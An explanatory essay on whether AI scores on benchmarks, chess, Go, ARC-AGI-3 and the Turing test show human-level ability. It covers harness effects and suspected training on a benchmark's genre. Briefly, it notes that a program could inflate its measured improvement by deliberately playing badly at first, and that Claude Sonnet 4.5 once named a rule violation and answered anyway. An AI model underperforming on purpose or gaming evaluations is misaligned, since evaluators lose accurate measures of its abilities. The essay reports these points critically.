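In board games, the best human players are easy to identify because they are famous and play for money. Most tests of language or medicine have no world champion, so researchers have to recruit people to test, and a machine can surpass "human performance" because those people did badly.

Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined claims of superhuman natural language understanding (NLU) in their 2023 paper *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* They focused on two benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, on which several programs had scored above the human baseline. In many cases, the people had answered only a small sample of the questions, while the programs had answered all of them. Many of these people were crowd workers hired online, and little information was available about their pay or training. Some of the official answers were also wrong, so a person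 could lose points for answering correctly, while a program trained on data with the same errors may learn to reproduce them.

In SQuAD, the task is to answer a question with a phrase from a passage. Its makers calculated the human score by comparing one person's phrase with phrases that other people had chosen, so someone could lose points for including an extra word without having misunderstood anything. A program that beats the human score may be better at guessing where annotators end their answers. Tedeschi and colleagues showed only that the scores couldn't establish that the programs were better than people, not that the programs were worse.

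CheXNet, the pneumonia program, was compared with only four radiologists. The study scored each reader from 0 to 1, combining the share of pneumonia cases the reader found with the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that were correct. CheXNet scored 0.435. Three radiologists scored between 0.356 and 0.383, and the best scored 0.442. With only 420 X-rays, the gap between CheXNet and the best radiologist is too small to show which was better. The study also had no independent diagnosis to check against, so a high score meant agreeing with the other readers. The radiologists worked without the patient histories or side-view X-rays they would often have in a hospital.

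The setting matters for the machine as well. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained similar programs on X-rays from some hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the programs did significantly worse at the new hospitals. They could also tell very accurately which hospital system an X-ray came from. If one hospital has many more pneumonia cases, that information helps a program guess who has pneumonia, but it doesn't help it assess the patient's lungs.

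### Performance and competence

In a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone explains what goes wrong in such comparisons. The paper distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Poor eyesight, a time limit or an awkward way of answering can hide competence. Psychologists are used to this problem with infants, who may know something that they can't yet show by reaching or speaking. Firestone recommends putting similar limits on both sides before concluding that one of them lacks an ability.

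Taking away the patient's history lowers the radiologists' scores without making the radiologists worse at medicine, so those scores understate their ability. AlphaStar's first wins may overstate its skill at strategy, because a player who sees more and acts faster can win a battle without a better strategy.

Firestone was mostly warning against hasty conclusions about what machines can't do, and the same caution applies to KataGo. Even so, KataGo seems to lack an idea about rings that amateurs pick up easily, and the evidence is against a shortage of time as the explanation. It still lost most of its games when it could search ten million positions before every move, and special training didn't make it reliable against rings of new shapes.

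Inferring competence from good performance is just as hasty. KataGo became strong enough at Go to beat Shin on even terms without learning to notice when a big ring of its own stones was about to be captured. We can safely assume that a human player that strong would notice, because people don't get that good at Go without learning to.

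## Does skill at one task indicate general ability in machines as it does in people?

In people, skill at one mental task is evidence of skill at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs and orangutans. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

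A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise in exact step. At a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, if we pick two people at random, whoever does better on one test will also do better on the other about two times in three, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

Psychologists summarise the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests with a general factor, or *g*, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. Some think *g* is a real property of the brain, such as its speed or efficiency. Others think that the tests draw on overlapping skills, or that developing one ability helps to develop others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that if either of these alternatives is right, *g* sums up a person's abilities without causing them.

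### What chess skill shows about a person

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Reasoning about new problems, short-term memory, mental speed and acquired knowledge each had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.25 with chess skill. The average, 0.24, accounts for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. If two participants were picked at random, the better chess player would also be the better reasoner about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

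Full IQ scores correlated more weakly with chess skill (0.10), too weakly to distinguish from zero. But this figure rests on only six results, one of which was strongly negative and came from a group of elite young players. Without that group, the correlation rises to 0.24. Surprisingly for a board game, chess skill correlated most with numerical ability (0.35) and least with visual and spatial ability (0.13).

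Chess skill correlated less strongly with reasoning among ranked players (0.14) than unranked ones (0.32), and less strongly among adults (0.11) than young players (0.32). Burgoyne and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. The adults all had rankings and most of the young players didn't, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. The ranked players were also fairly similar in strength, which by itself lowers a correlation, just as height would predict little about skill among basketball players who are all over two metres tall.

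Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play, according to Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*. On an IQ test that is 7 or 8 points. This could be because chess makes people cleverer, or because cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

Sala and Gobet, in *Beyond the 64 Squares*, pooled 24 studies of chess lessons with 5,221 participants. Children who took lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more on school subjects and cognitive tests than children who didn't. But most of the studies compared chess with doing nothing special, and any exciting new activity might have helped. In the only study that gave the other children an alternative activity, the advantage of chess was just a tenth of a standard deviation. One study is weak evidence, but research on music lessons shows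 the same pattern with many more comparisons. The benefit of music lessons was 0.25 standard deviations when the other children did nothing and 0.03 when they did another activity.

Chess skill is a modest sign of general ability in people, probably because general ability helps them acquire the skill, rather than because chess builds general ability. Much of what a master learns is specific to the game, such as tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces. A machine's chess skill would not indicate general ability if the machine acquired it some other way.

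### Why the inference fails for a chess engine

Most of the abilities we assume a chess champion has are ones that nearly everybody has. We take for granted that Garry Kasparov can hold a conversation, recognise his friends and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Correlations describe differences between people, so an ability that everybody has in equal measure can't correlate with chess skill.

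When we infer a chess champion's general ability, we rely on the weak correlation between chess and other abilities, and on the fact that the champion is human. The second fact supports nearly all of the inference, and it isn't true of a chess engine. Engines range from feeble to far stronger than any person, but all of them would score zero on a vocabulary test, and making Stockfish 500 points stronger wouldn't change its score. The correlation between engines' chess ratings and their vocabulary scores is undefined, because the vocabulary scores never vary.

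One could give the machine a wider set of tests. After IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its makers had designed it for that show and that it would probably do badly at reasoning. He proposed a new set of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. In the harder version of his challenge, the makers couldn't add data or programming to suit the tests.

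One common IQ test asks people to listen to a string of digits and repeat it. The test works on people because they need good short-term memory to do well, and short-term memory tends to go with other abilities. A cheap voice recorder would get a perfect score without having those other abilities. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers have to show that a test measures the ability they care about, and can't assume this from a high score. Even if they have shown this for people, they still need separate evidence for machines.

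*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes a test in which the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. Good players avoid boxes that can't contain the token. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the harder picture version when they had to remember their moves, and people scored almost perfectly when they had a record of them. The LLMs always had a record of their moves, yet several scored near zero on the picture version.

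A low score in a person would suggest a poor memory, but the models had nothing to remember. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture. The description contained no new information, so the model had apparently struggled to use what was in the picture. The human group was too small for the exact scores to mean much, but it would be a serious mistake to read both sets of results as measurements of memory.

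### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people have often been hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

Moravec used evolution to explain why chess and algebra were easier to automate than vision and common sense. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make us very good at both, and we do them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because we are bad at it. A task that people do badly may not need much computation. If Moravec was right, early AI researchers had the order of difficulty backwards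 when they expected vision and common sense to follow soon after chess and algebra.

The paradox has held up only in part. Machines now recognise faces and transcribe speech very well, and LLMs can talk about everyday matters, all of which only people once found easy. Machines are still weak at physical tasks. Noah Smith included highly capable robots among the things he thought AI lacked and would need to take control of the planet.

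Haznitrama and colleagues used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the player works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fills in the missing cell. People get about 81% right when the cells contain shapes, but nine people who tried a version made of letters and symbols got only about 44%. The models, by contrast, generally did better with text. On the text versions of all three tests in the study, the best models matched or beat the people. This is roughly what Moravec would have predicted, since looking at shapes is an older skill than manipulating symbols.

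His evolutionary explanation fits other cases less well. Language is far younger than vision, yet programs could identify objects in photographs years before they could hold a decent conversation. Adding long numbers is a recent human skill, and LLMs still make mistakes at it. The availability of training examples may better explain which skills programs learn first. The internet contains vast amounts of text and many labelled photographs, but hardly any record of what a hand feels as it ties a shoelace.

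The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, rather than predicting which will be hard. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but nobody writes about them as paradoxes. Even so, Moravec's examples show that a machine can succeed at something people find difficult without being able to do what they find easy.

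### Do language models have a general ability?

The question is harder to answer for LLMs than for chess engines, because LLMs do many things and their scores vary on all of them. Ilić and Gignac analyzed the results of 591 LLMs on 12 tests covering subjects such as mathematics, history, health and common sense. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, much higher than it is in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between the models' scores.

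Some of this is due to the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, too many for a person to answer well before tiring, and longer tests give steadier scores and therefore higher correlations. But the average correlation was still 0.63 for the shorter tests. The set was also narrow, with nothing on spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac allowed for this by comparing the result with verbal IQ tests alone, and the human figure was still lower, at 0.55 to 0.60.

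Doing well at one task seems to be better evidence of general ability in an LLM than in a person. The main reason for doubt is that LLMs differ enormously in size, which could link their scores on different tasks just as age links shoe size and reading ability among children aged 5 to 15. Kearns argues that the general factor in LLMs is largely a stand-in for the number of adjustable settings in the model, and that nothing comparable happens in human populations. *AI Cartography* (2026) also finds that a general factor related to size dominates benchmark scores.

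Model size can't fully explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the correlation between the two was only 0.54, and going from 100 million parameters to 10 billion helped much more than later increases did. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different skills improve at different rates as models grow. I wouldn't dismiss the factor just because size drives it. If making a model bigger improves its history, mathematics and common sense together, then size is a common cause of those abilities, unlike children's foot size, which correlates with reading ability only because both increase with age.

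Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the differences among 19 models on five benchmarks, and still accounted for 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time.

He also suggests that the general factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the differences on four benchmarks, compared with 64% among those released from September 2024 on. But the later group contained four models, far too few to establish a trend, as he acknowledges. When he instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the factor explained more than 90% of the differences throughout.

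Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that LLMs have human-level intelligence, since dogs have a general factor too. Correlations depend on whether the same models score higher than the others on different tests, and they can be just as high if all the models do badly on every test. These correlations also don't cover tasks outside the benchmarks. A model's history score is a good guide to how it will rank on a health test, but not to whether it can add two 20-digit numbers.

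Ilić and Gignac leave open whether they have found general intelligence or only general achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. A school leaver who had read every textbook would also do well in every subject. To distinguish intelligence from achievement, one would have to test the model on something it wasn't trained on.

### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

François Chollet, who then worked at Google, made this the basis of a definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a high score measures skill, and that a developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited practice. A system's intelligence is instead its efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each task, leaving out some weights, his formula comes to

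difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. The top of the fraction is larger when the test situations differ more from those the system has practised on. Two systems can reach the same skill, and the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is the more intelligent.

Chess shows how much differences in practice can matter when comparing a machine's skill with a person's. A grandmaster who played ten games a day for twenty years, a generous estimate, would have played 73,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million in training, about 600 times as many. Even if the grandmaster also studied three of other people's games for every one played, AlphaZero's total would be about 150 times larger.

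The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaZero, which ended up much stronger than any grandmaster. But even if it had needed only a tenth of its games to reach grandmaster level, that would still be 60 times the grandmaster's 73,000. A grandmaster who takes up shogi also already knows from chess how to plan, how to set a trap and why an exposed king is in danger, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for shogi.

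Chollet measures experience by the useful information it provides rather than by the number of games, so a thousand nearly identical games would add little to AlphaZero's total. The ratio of 600 is therefore only a rough illustration of his measure. Finding the real value would require knowing how much useful information the program got from each game, and information of this kind can't be calculated exactly in general.

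The findings on human chess players fit his argument fairly well. If practice can produce skill, chess skill should indicate less about people's reasoning the more they have practiced. Burgoyne and colleagues did find a weaker link between chess skill and reasoning among ranked players and adults, but age and ranking overlap, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a way to measure learning without penalizing practice. They would test programs on many different games, with a fixed amount of computing time for each. A program could use any share of that time to learn before switching permanently to a phase in which its results count. They decided against simply rewarding improvement, because a program could then inflate its improvement by deliberately playing badly at the start.

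Under their rules, a program may play millions of quick games as long as it stays within the budget. AlphaZero looks much better by this measure. Its training would have taken a single chip about five years, and few people become grandmasters that quickly. Whether the person or the program learns more efficiently depends on if we count games or time, and the choice isn't obvious. A computer can play practice games quickly and at almost no cost, but a learner that needs millions of attempts is impractical where each one is slow and expensive.

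### What people start with

Counting only practice games leaves out most of a person's preparation for chess. Evolution has given people brains that readily pick out objects, follow movement and guess what an opponent wants. Culture adds language, schooling and books that condense centuries of other people's games. AlphaZero started with the rules, a search method and a network suited to boards, and it had to learn everything else.

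Chollet anticipated this by including prior knowledge in his formula, but prior knowledge is hard to measure. If we count everything that went into producing it, including every animal that lived during our evolution, human learning looks far less efficient than AlphaZero's. If we count only the information that a newborn inherits, the total is small. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in under a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Chollet's definition counts the inherited information but not the evolution that produced it. That seems right for judging a learner, since a child didn't do the evolving, but it is a choice that favours people.

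In practice, he avoided the calculation by giving people and machines the same starting knowledge. The ARC puzzles, which he published with the paper, use coloured grids and are meant to require only ideas that nearly everyone learns early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has a different rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games.

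An LLM can often pick up a new task immediately from a few examples, but it has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that training counts as experience, the LLM is a slow learner with a huge amount of practice, but if it counts as the model's equivalent of evolution and schooling, the LLM is a quick learner that started with a great deal of knowledge. Chollet's formula gives the same result either way, because prior knowledge and experience are both in the denominator.

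## How well do general-purpose models play games?

KataGo and Stockfish each play one game extremely well and can do nothing else. LLMs can write, translate, program and prove theorems, and their makers don't build them mainly to play games. If general ability led to skill at games, LLMs should play chess well.

### Chess as text

An LLM plays chess through text. It receives either the moves so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", or a line of letters and numbers that describes the position, and then writes its next move.

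Someone reading a list of chess moves has to replay the game to know where every piece stands. "Nf3", for example, means that a knight has moved to the square f3, but doesn't show which square it left. A chess engine stores the position, updates it after each move and chooses only from legal moves. An LLM has no such built-in record and can write any text, including a move for a bishop that its opponent captured ten moves ago.

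Knowing where the pieces are isn't always enough to tell whether a move is legal, because some rules depend on earlier moves. A king that has moved can no longer castle (a special move with the rook), even if it has returned to its original square and the board may look the same as before. A model trained on recorded games may write the move anyway because castling is so common in them.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole game. A model with a 99% chance of writing a legal move each time would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only about 67% of the time. *ChessQA* (2025) reports that models have trouble converting a list of moves into the resulting position when the game is long.

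Researchers also test knowledge of the rules separately from playing strength. In *ChessArena* (2025), a model is given a board and a square and must name the piece there and list all its legal moves, or answer that it has none. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test with 500 impossible positions, such as a board with two white kings, in which the model is supposed to refuse to say who is winning. In a single case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the violation and then evaluated the position anyway, which shows that a model can state a rule without acting on it.

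### From club player to novice?

In 2023 Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1750, close to that of a strong club player. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) compares that estimate with a rating of about 2630 for a language model trained only on chess. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that a model trained to predict text can play well if the text is all chess. An older model based on GPT-2 didn't finish any games against the weakest version of Stockfish in the comparison, because it kept making illegal moves.

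By the Elo formula, a player rated 1750 could expect about one draw in 21,000 games against an engine rated 3600. Even if that figure is far off, the LLM is clearly much weaker than a dedicated engine.

Many LLMs need much weaker opponents. *LLM CHESS* (2025) has them play full games against a program that picks legal moves at random. Models also play engines with fixed ratings, and the researchers then look for the rating R at which

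Σ (S − E(R)) = 0

S is the result of each game, and E(R) is the score that the Elo formula predicts for a player rated R. A model that scored 25% against an engine rated 1000 would be rated about 809. If the model lost every game, no rating would satisfy the equation, so the opponent has to be weak enough for the model to score some points.

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, and Google DeepMind held a chess tournament for eight LLMs. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reproduces the launch post, which includes the warning that LLMs played games "not very well atm". Each knockout match lasted up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points went through, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament.

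Four games are too few to show reliably which of two models is stronger, so the organisers also ranked the models over many more games. Chessdom reports that each pair played more than 40 games, using only text, with no tools and no software to validate the moves. With tools, a model could run Stockfish and just copy its moves.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash later took the top two places, well above the previous Gemini generation, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Google credits them with strategic reasoning about familiar ideas such as king safety. But these ratings come from games between models, so, like engine ratings, they don't show how the models would do against people.

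Some evidence suggests that LLMs were still poor players in mid-2026. A July note on a test called ChessBench, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, describes them as barely novice-level players that lose track of the board and sometimes make illegal moves. Claude wrote the note's summary, so this is weak evidence, and it gives no reason to think that every leading model plays equally badly.

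If the note is right, leading models in 2026 played worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did in 2023, although they were far better at nearly everything else. This is possibly because the older model could simply continue a game record like those in its training data, while companies have adapted newer models for conversation and other work. In that case, chess skill would be a poor guide to general ability even among LLMs. Playing chess badly wouldn't show that the newer models lacked general ability, since most people play it badly too.

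### Games without instructions

Chess is a familiar game with centuries of written advice. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can learn games it has never seen. It follows foundation co-founder François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

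The designers tried to prevent a player from solving several games with one trick. They considered two games too similar if they could find a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

In a game called cd82, the player has to copy a target picture by turning a container the right way before dipping it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to use the two together to make the picture.

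Models also mistook new games for old ones, which shows that prior knowledge can be a handicap. GPT-5.5 identified a game about combinations of keys as possibly Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

### What the percentages mean

ARC-AGI-3 scores a completed level as

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions taken by a roughly average person among those who finished the level, and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Each level's score has a cap slightly above 100%, and unfinished levels count as zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first.

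A model that finishes three of the five levels, taking twice as many actions as the human baseline, gets 25% on those levels. They make up 6/15 of the game, so its total score is 10%.

These scores depend on both how much of each game a model completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* interprets a score of 7.8% as solving fewer than one game in ten, but a model could get that score by finishing every level of every game with about 3.6 times as many actions as people. It could also get that score by playing a few games well and making no progress in the rest.

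The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. One person couldn't necessarily finish them all. Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI used the official records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a modest human score, but its estimate is consistent with how the benchmark works, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, while an average over all testers includes them.

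### The rise in 2026

These are the main scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps hidden but has to send to the companies' systems during testing.

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | official, at release in March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | official | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | official | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | official | 30.2% |
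| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The starting figure depends slightly on the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, using the second-best of ten human players as the baseline. The foundation adopted an easier baseline in April, and its revised paper gives 0.50%. A model would average 0.50% on five-level games if it finished only the first level of each and took between three and four times as many actions as people.

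Opus 5's jump in July is hard to interpret. The foundation attributed it to better reasoning and reported that the model had written its own equations for reflections. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games.

Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to that suspicion. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one genre, though the results can't establish what Anthropic did.

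The foundation had already found signs of something similar with its older grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC, so it had evidently been trained on many such puzzles. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that a program confirms, all without access to the hidden test.

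### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that gives a model its inputs, memory and tools. The foundation originally refused to use special harnesses for official scores because some contain a lot of human help. One built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again.

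The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model reached the end.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of deleting its oldest part. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder hidden games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

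Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He said it was fair to use settings that were available to every customer and not developed for this benchmark, but not harnesses that contained knowledge of it. The foundation now reports two scores. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for retaining reasoning and shortening conversations.

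ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. If "none" left no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain in that row probably came from compaction. The model may also have reasoned in its visible replies, which could explain why "none" beat "low" on the Standard harness, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

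TNW's headline goes too far. The adapter doesn't contain the rules of the games, so Astra still had to discover them. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Both the model and the harness mattered. But TNW is right to object to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as its own launch coverage had done. Under the common interface, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

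The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and that memory doesn't count as an outside aid. The foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness.

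OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure much further improvement. Astra does so with the adapter but not with the Standard harness. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### Is learning a new game better evidence?

On the whole, general-purpose models play games well. AlphaZero received the rules of chess and then practised on 44 million games, whereas Astra had to work out what each key did and what counted as winning, with no practice on that game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

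These results cover many games. The scoring also penalizes exploratory moves, so a program that tried every possible move would score low even if it eventually won. The results therefore support a broader conclusion than a chess rating does, especially since the same model can also do things unrelated to games.

The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game. A model can compute for as long as the test allows before pressing a key, and the score doesn't account for what it learned in training. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers' basic pay was about $13 per game attempted. Computing may get cheaper, but for now Astra is more efficient than people only in the number of actions it takes.

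The hidden games also don't all carry equal weight as evidence. The foundation keeps another 55 games fully private for a competition in which programs run without network access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 for a program that had one graphics processor and nine hours. The paper attributes the difficulty to perception rather than planning, whereas the foundation had concluded that perceiving the grid wasn't what held leading models back. Both could be right about different systems, since a small program may struggle to make out objects that a large model recognises easily. The competition score can't be compared directly with Astra's, because Astra played different games with far more computing power.

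ARC-AGI-3's games are also more alike than the tasks in a broader test of general ability would be. They all use small coloured grids, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each level has a definite end. A model could become very good at learning games like these and still be slow to learn a job in which other people change their plans and disagree about what counts as success.

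Success outside the genre would help to answer this doubt. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But this is only one success, and the model's training data probably included a great deal about the original game. A stronger test would use many kinds of games published after the model was trained, with its failures reported as well.

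## Does passing for human in conversation show human-level intelligence?

Holding a convincing conversation looks like better evidence of general intelligence than winning at a game, because a conversation can turn to almost any subject and, unlike a game, has no rules to discover and no definite end. Turing proposed a test based on conversation in 1950, and language models now pass a version of it.

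### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a party game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator tell which of them is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Researchers usually play a simpler version of Turing's imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both claim to be human, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably pick out the person. Typing keeps looks and voices from influencing the judge. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, so he seems to have expected judges to test the intellect.

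Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these numbers belong to the forecast and not to the test, though people often treat them as the pass mark. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so a machine could fulfil the forecast even if judges did much better than guessing. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed, and said it would take at least 100 years.

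Philosophers disagree about what passing was supposed to prove. Ned Block reads Turing as offering a behaviourist definition, on which being intelligent is just behaving in a certain way. But Turing said he was replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about the game instead of attempting a definition. He also allowed that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and play the game badly for that reason, which would be impossible if thinking just meant playing the game well. It seems more natural to read him as proposing that passing is very good evidence of thinking.

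Defining intelligence as the ability to pass for human in conversation fails if anyone can describe a machine that would pass without being intelligent, even a machine nobody could build. Passing is still good evidence of intelligence as long as the machines we actually meet are unlikely to pass without it.

### Two programs that fooled people

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords and rephrases what the user typed. If someone types "I am unhappy", it can ask how long they have been unhappy, and if it finds no keyword it can say "Please go on". A therapist can keep asking questions without knowing anything about the world, so the role hid how little the program could do. Weizenbaum hadn't meant ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test, and he was alarmed that people confided in it.

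Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. At a Royal Society event in London in 2014, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges, a threshold they took from Turing's forecast. But two thirds of the judges had judged it correctly, and judges could attribute its clumsy sentences and gaps in knowledge to the boy's age and second language.

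### From two parties to three

LLMs did much better than these programs even in early tests. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or an LLM. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was an LLM. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a later test with five-minute conversations, in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. They recognised real people as human 67% of the time, so the title slightly overstates the result.

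In both tests the judge talked to one partner at a time, so a judge who trusted everybody would let every machine pass. General trustfulness doesn't help the machine if the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and knows that exactly one is human. In side-by-side tests, judges had picked out older LLMs more than 90% of the time.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

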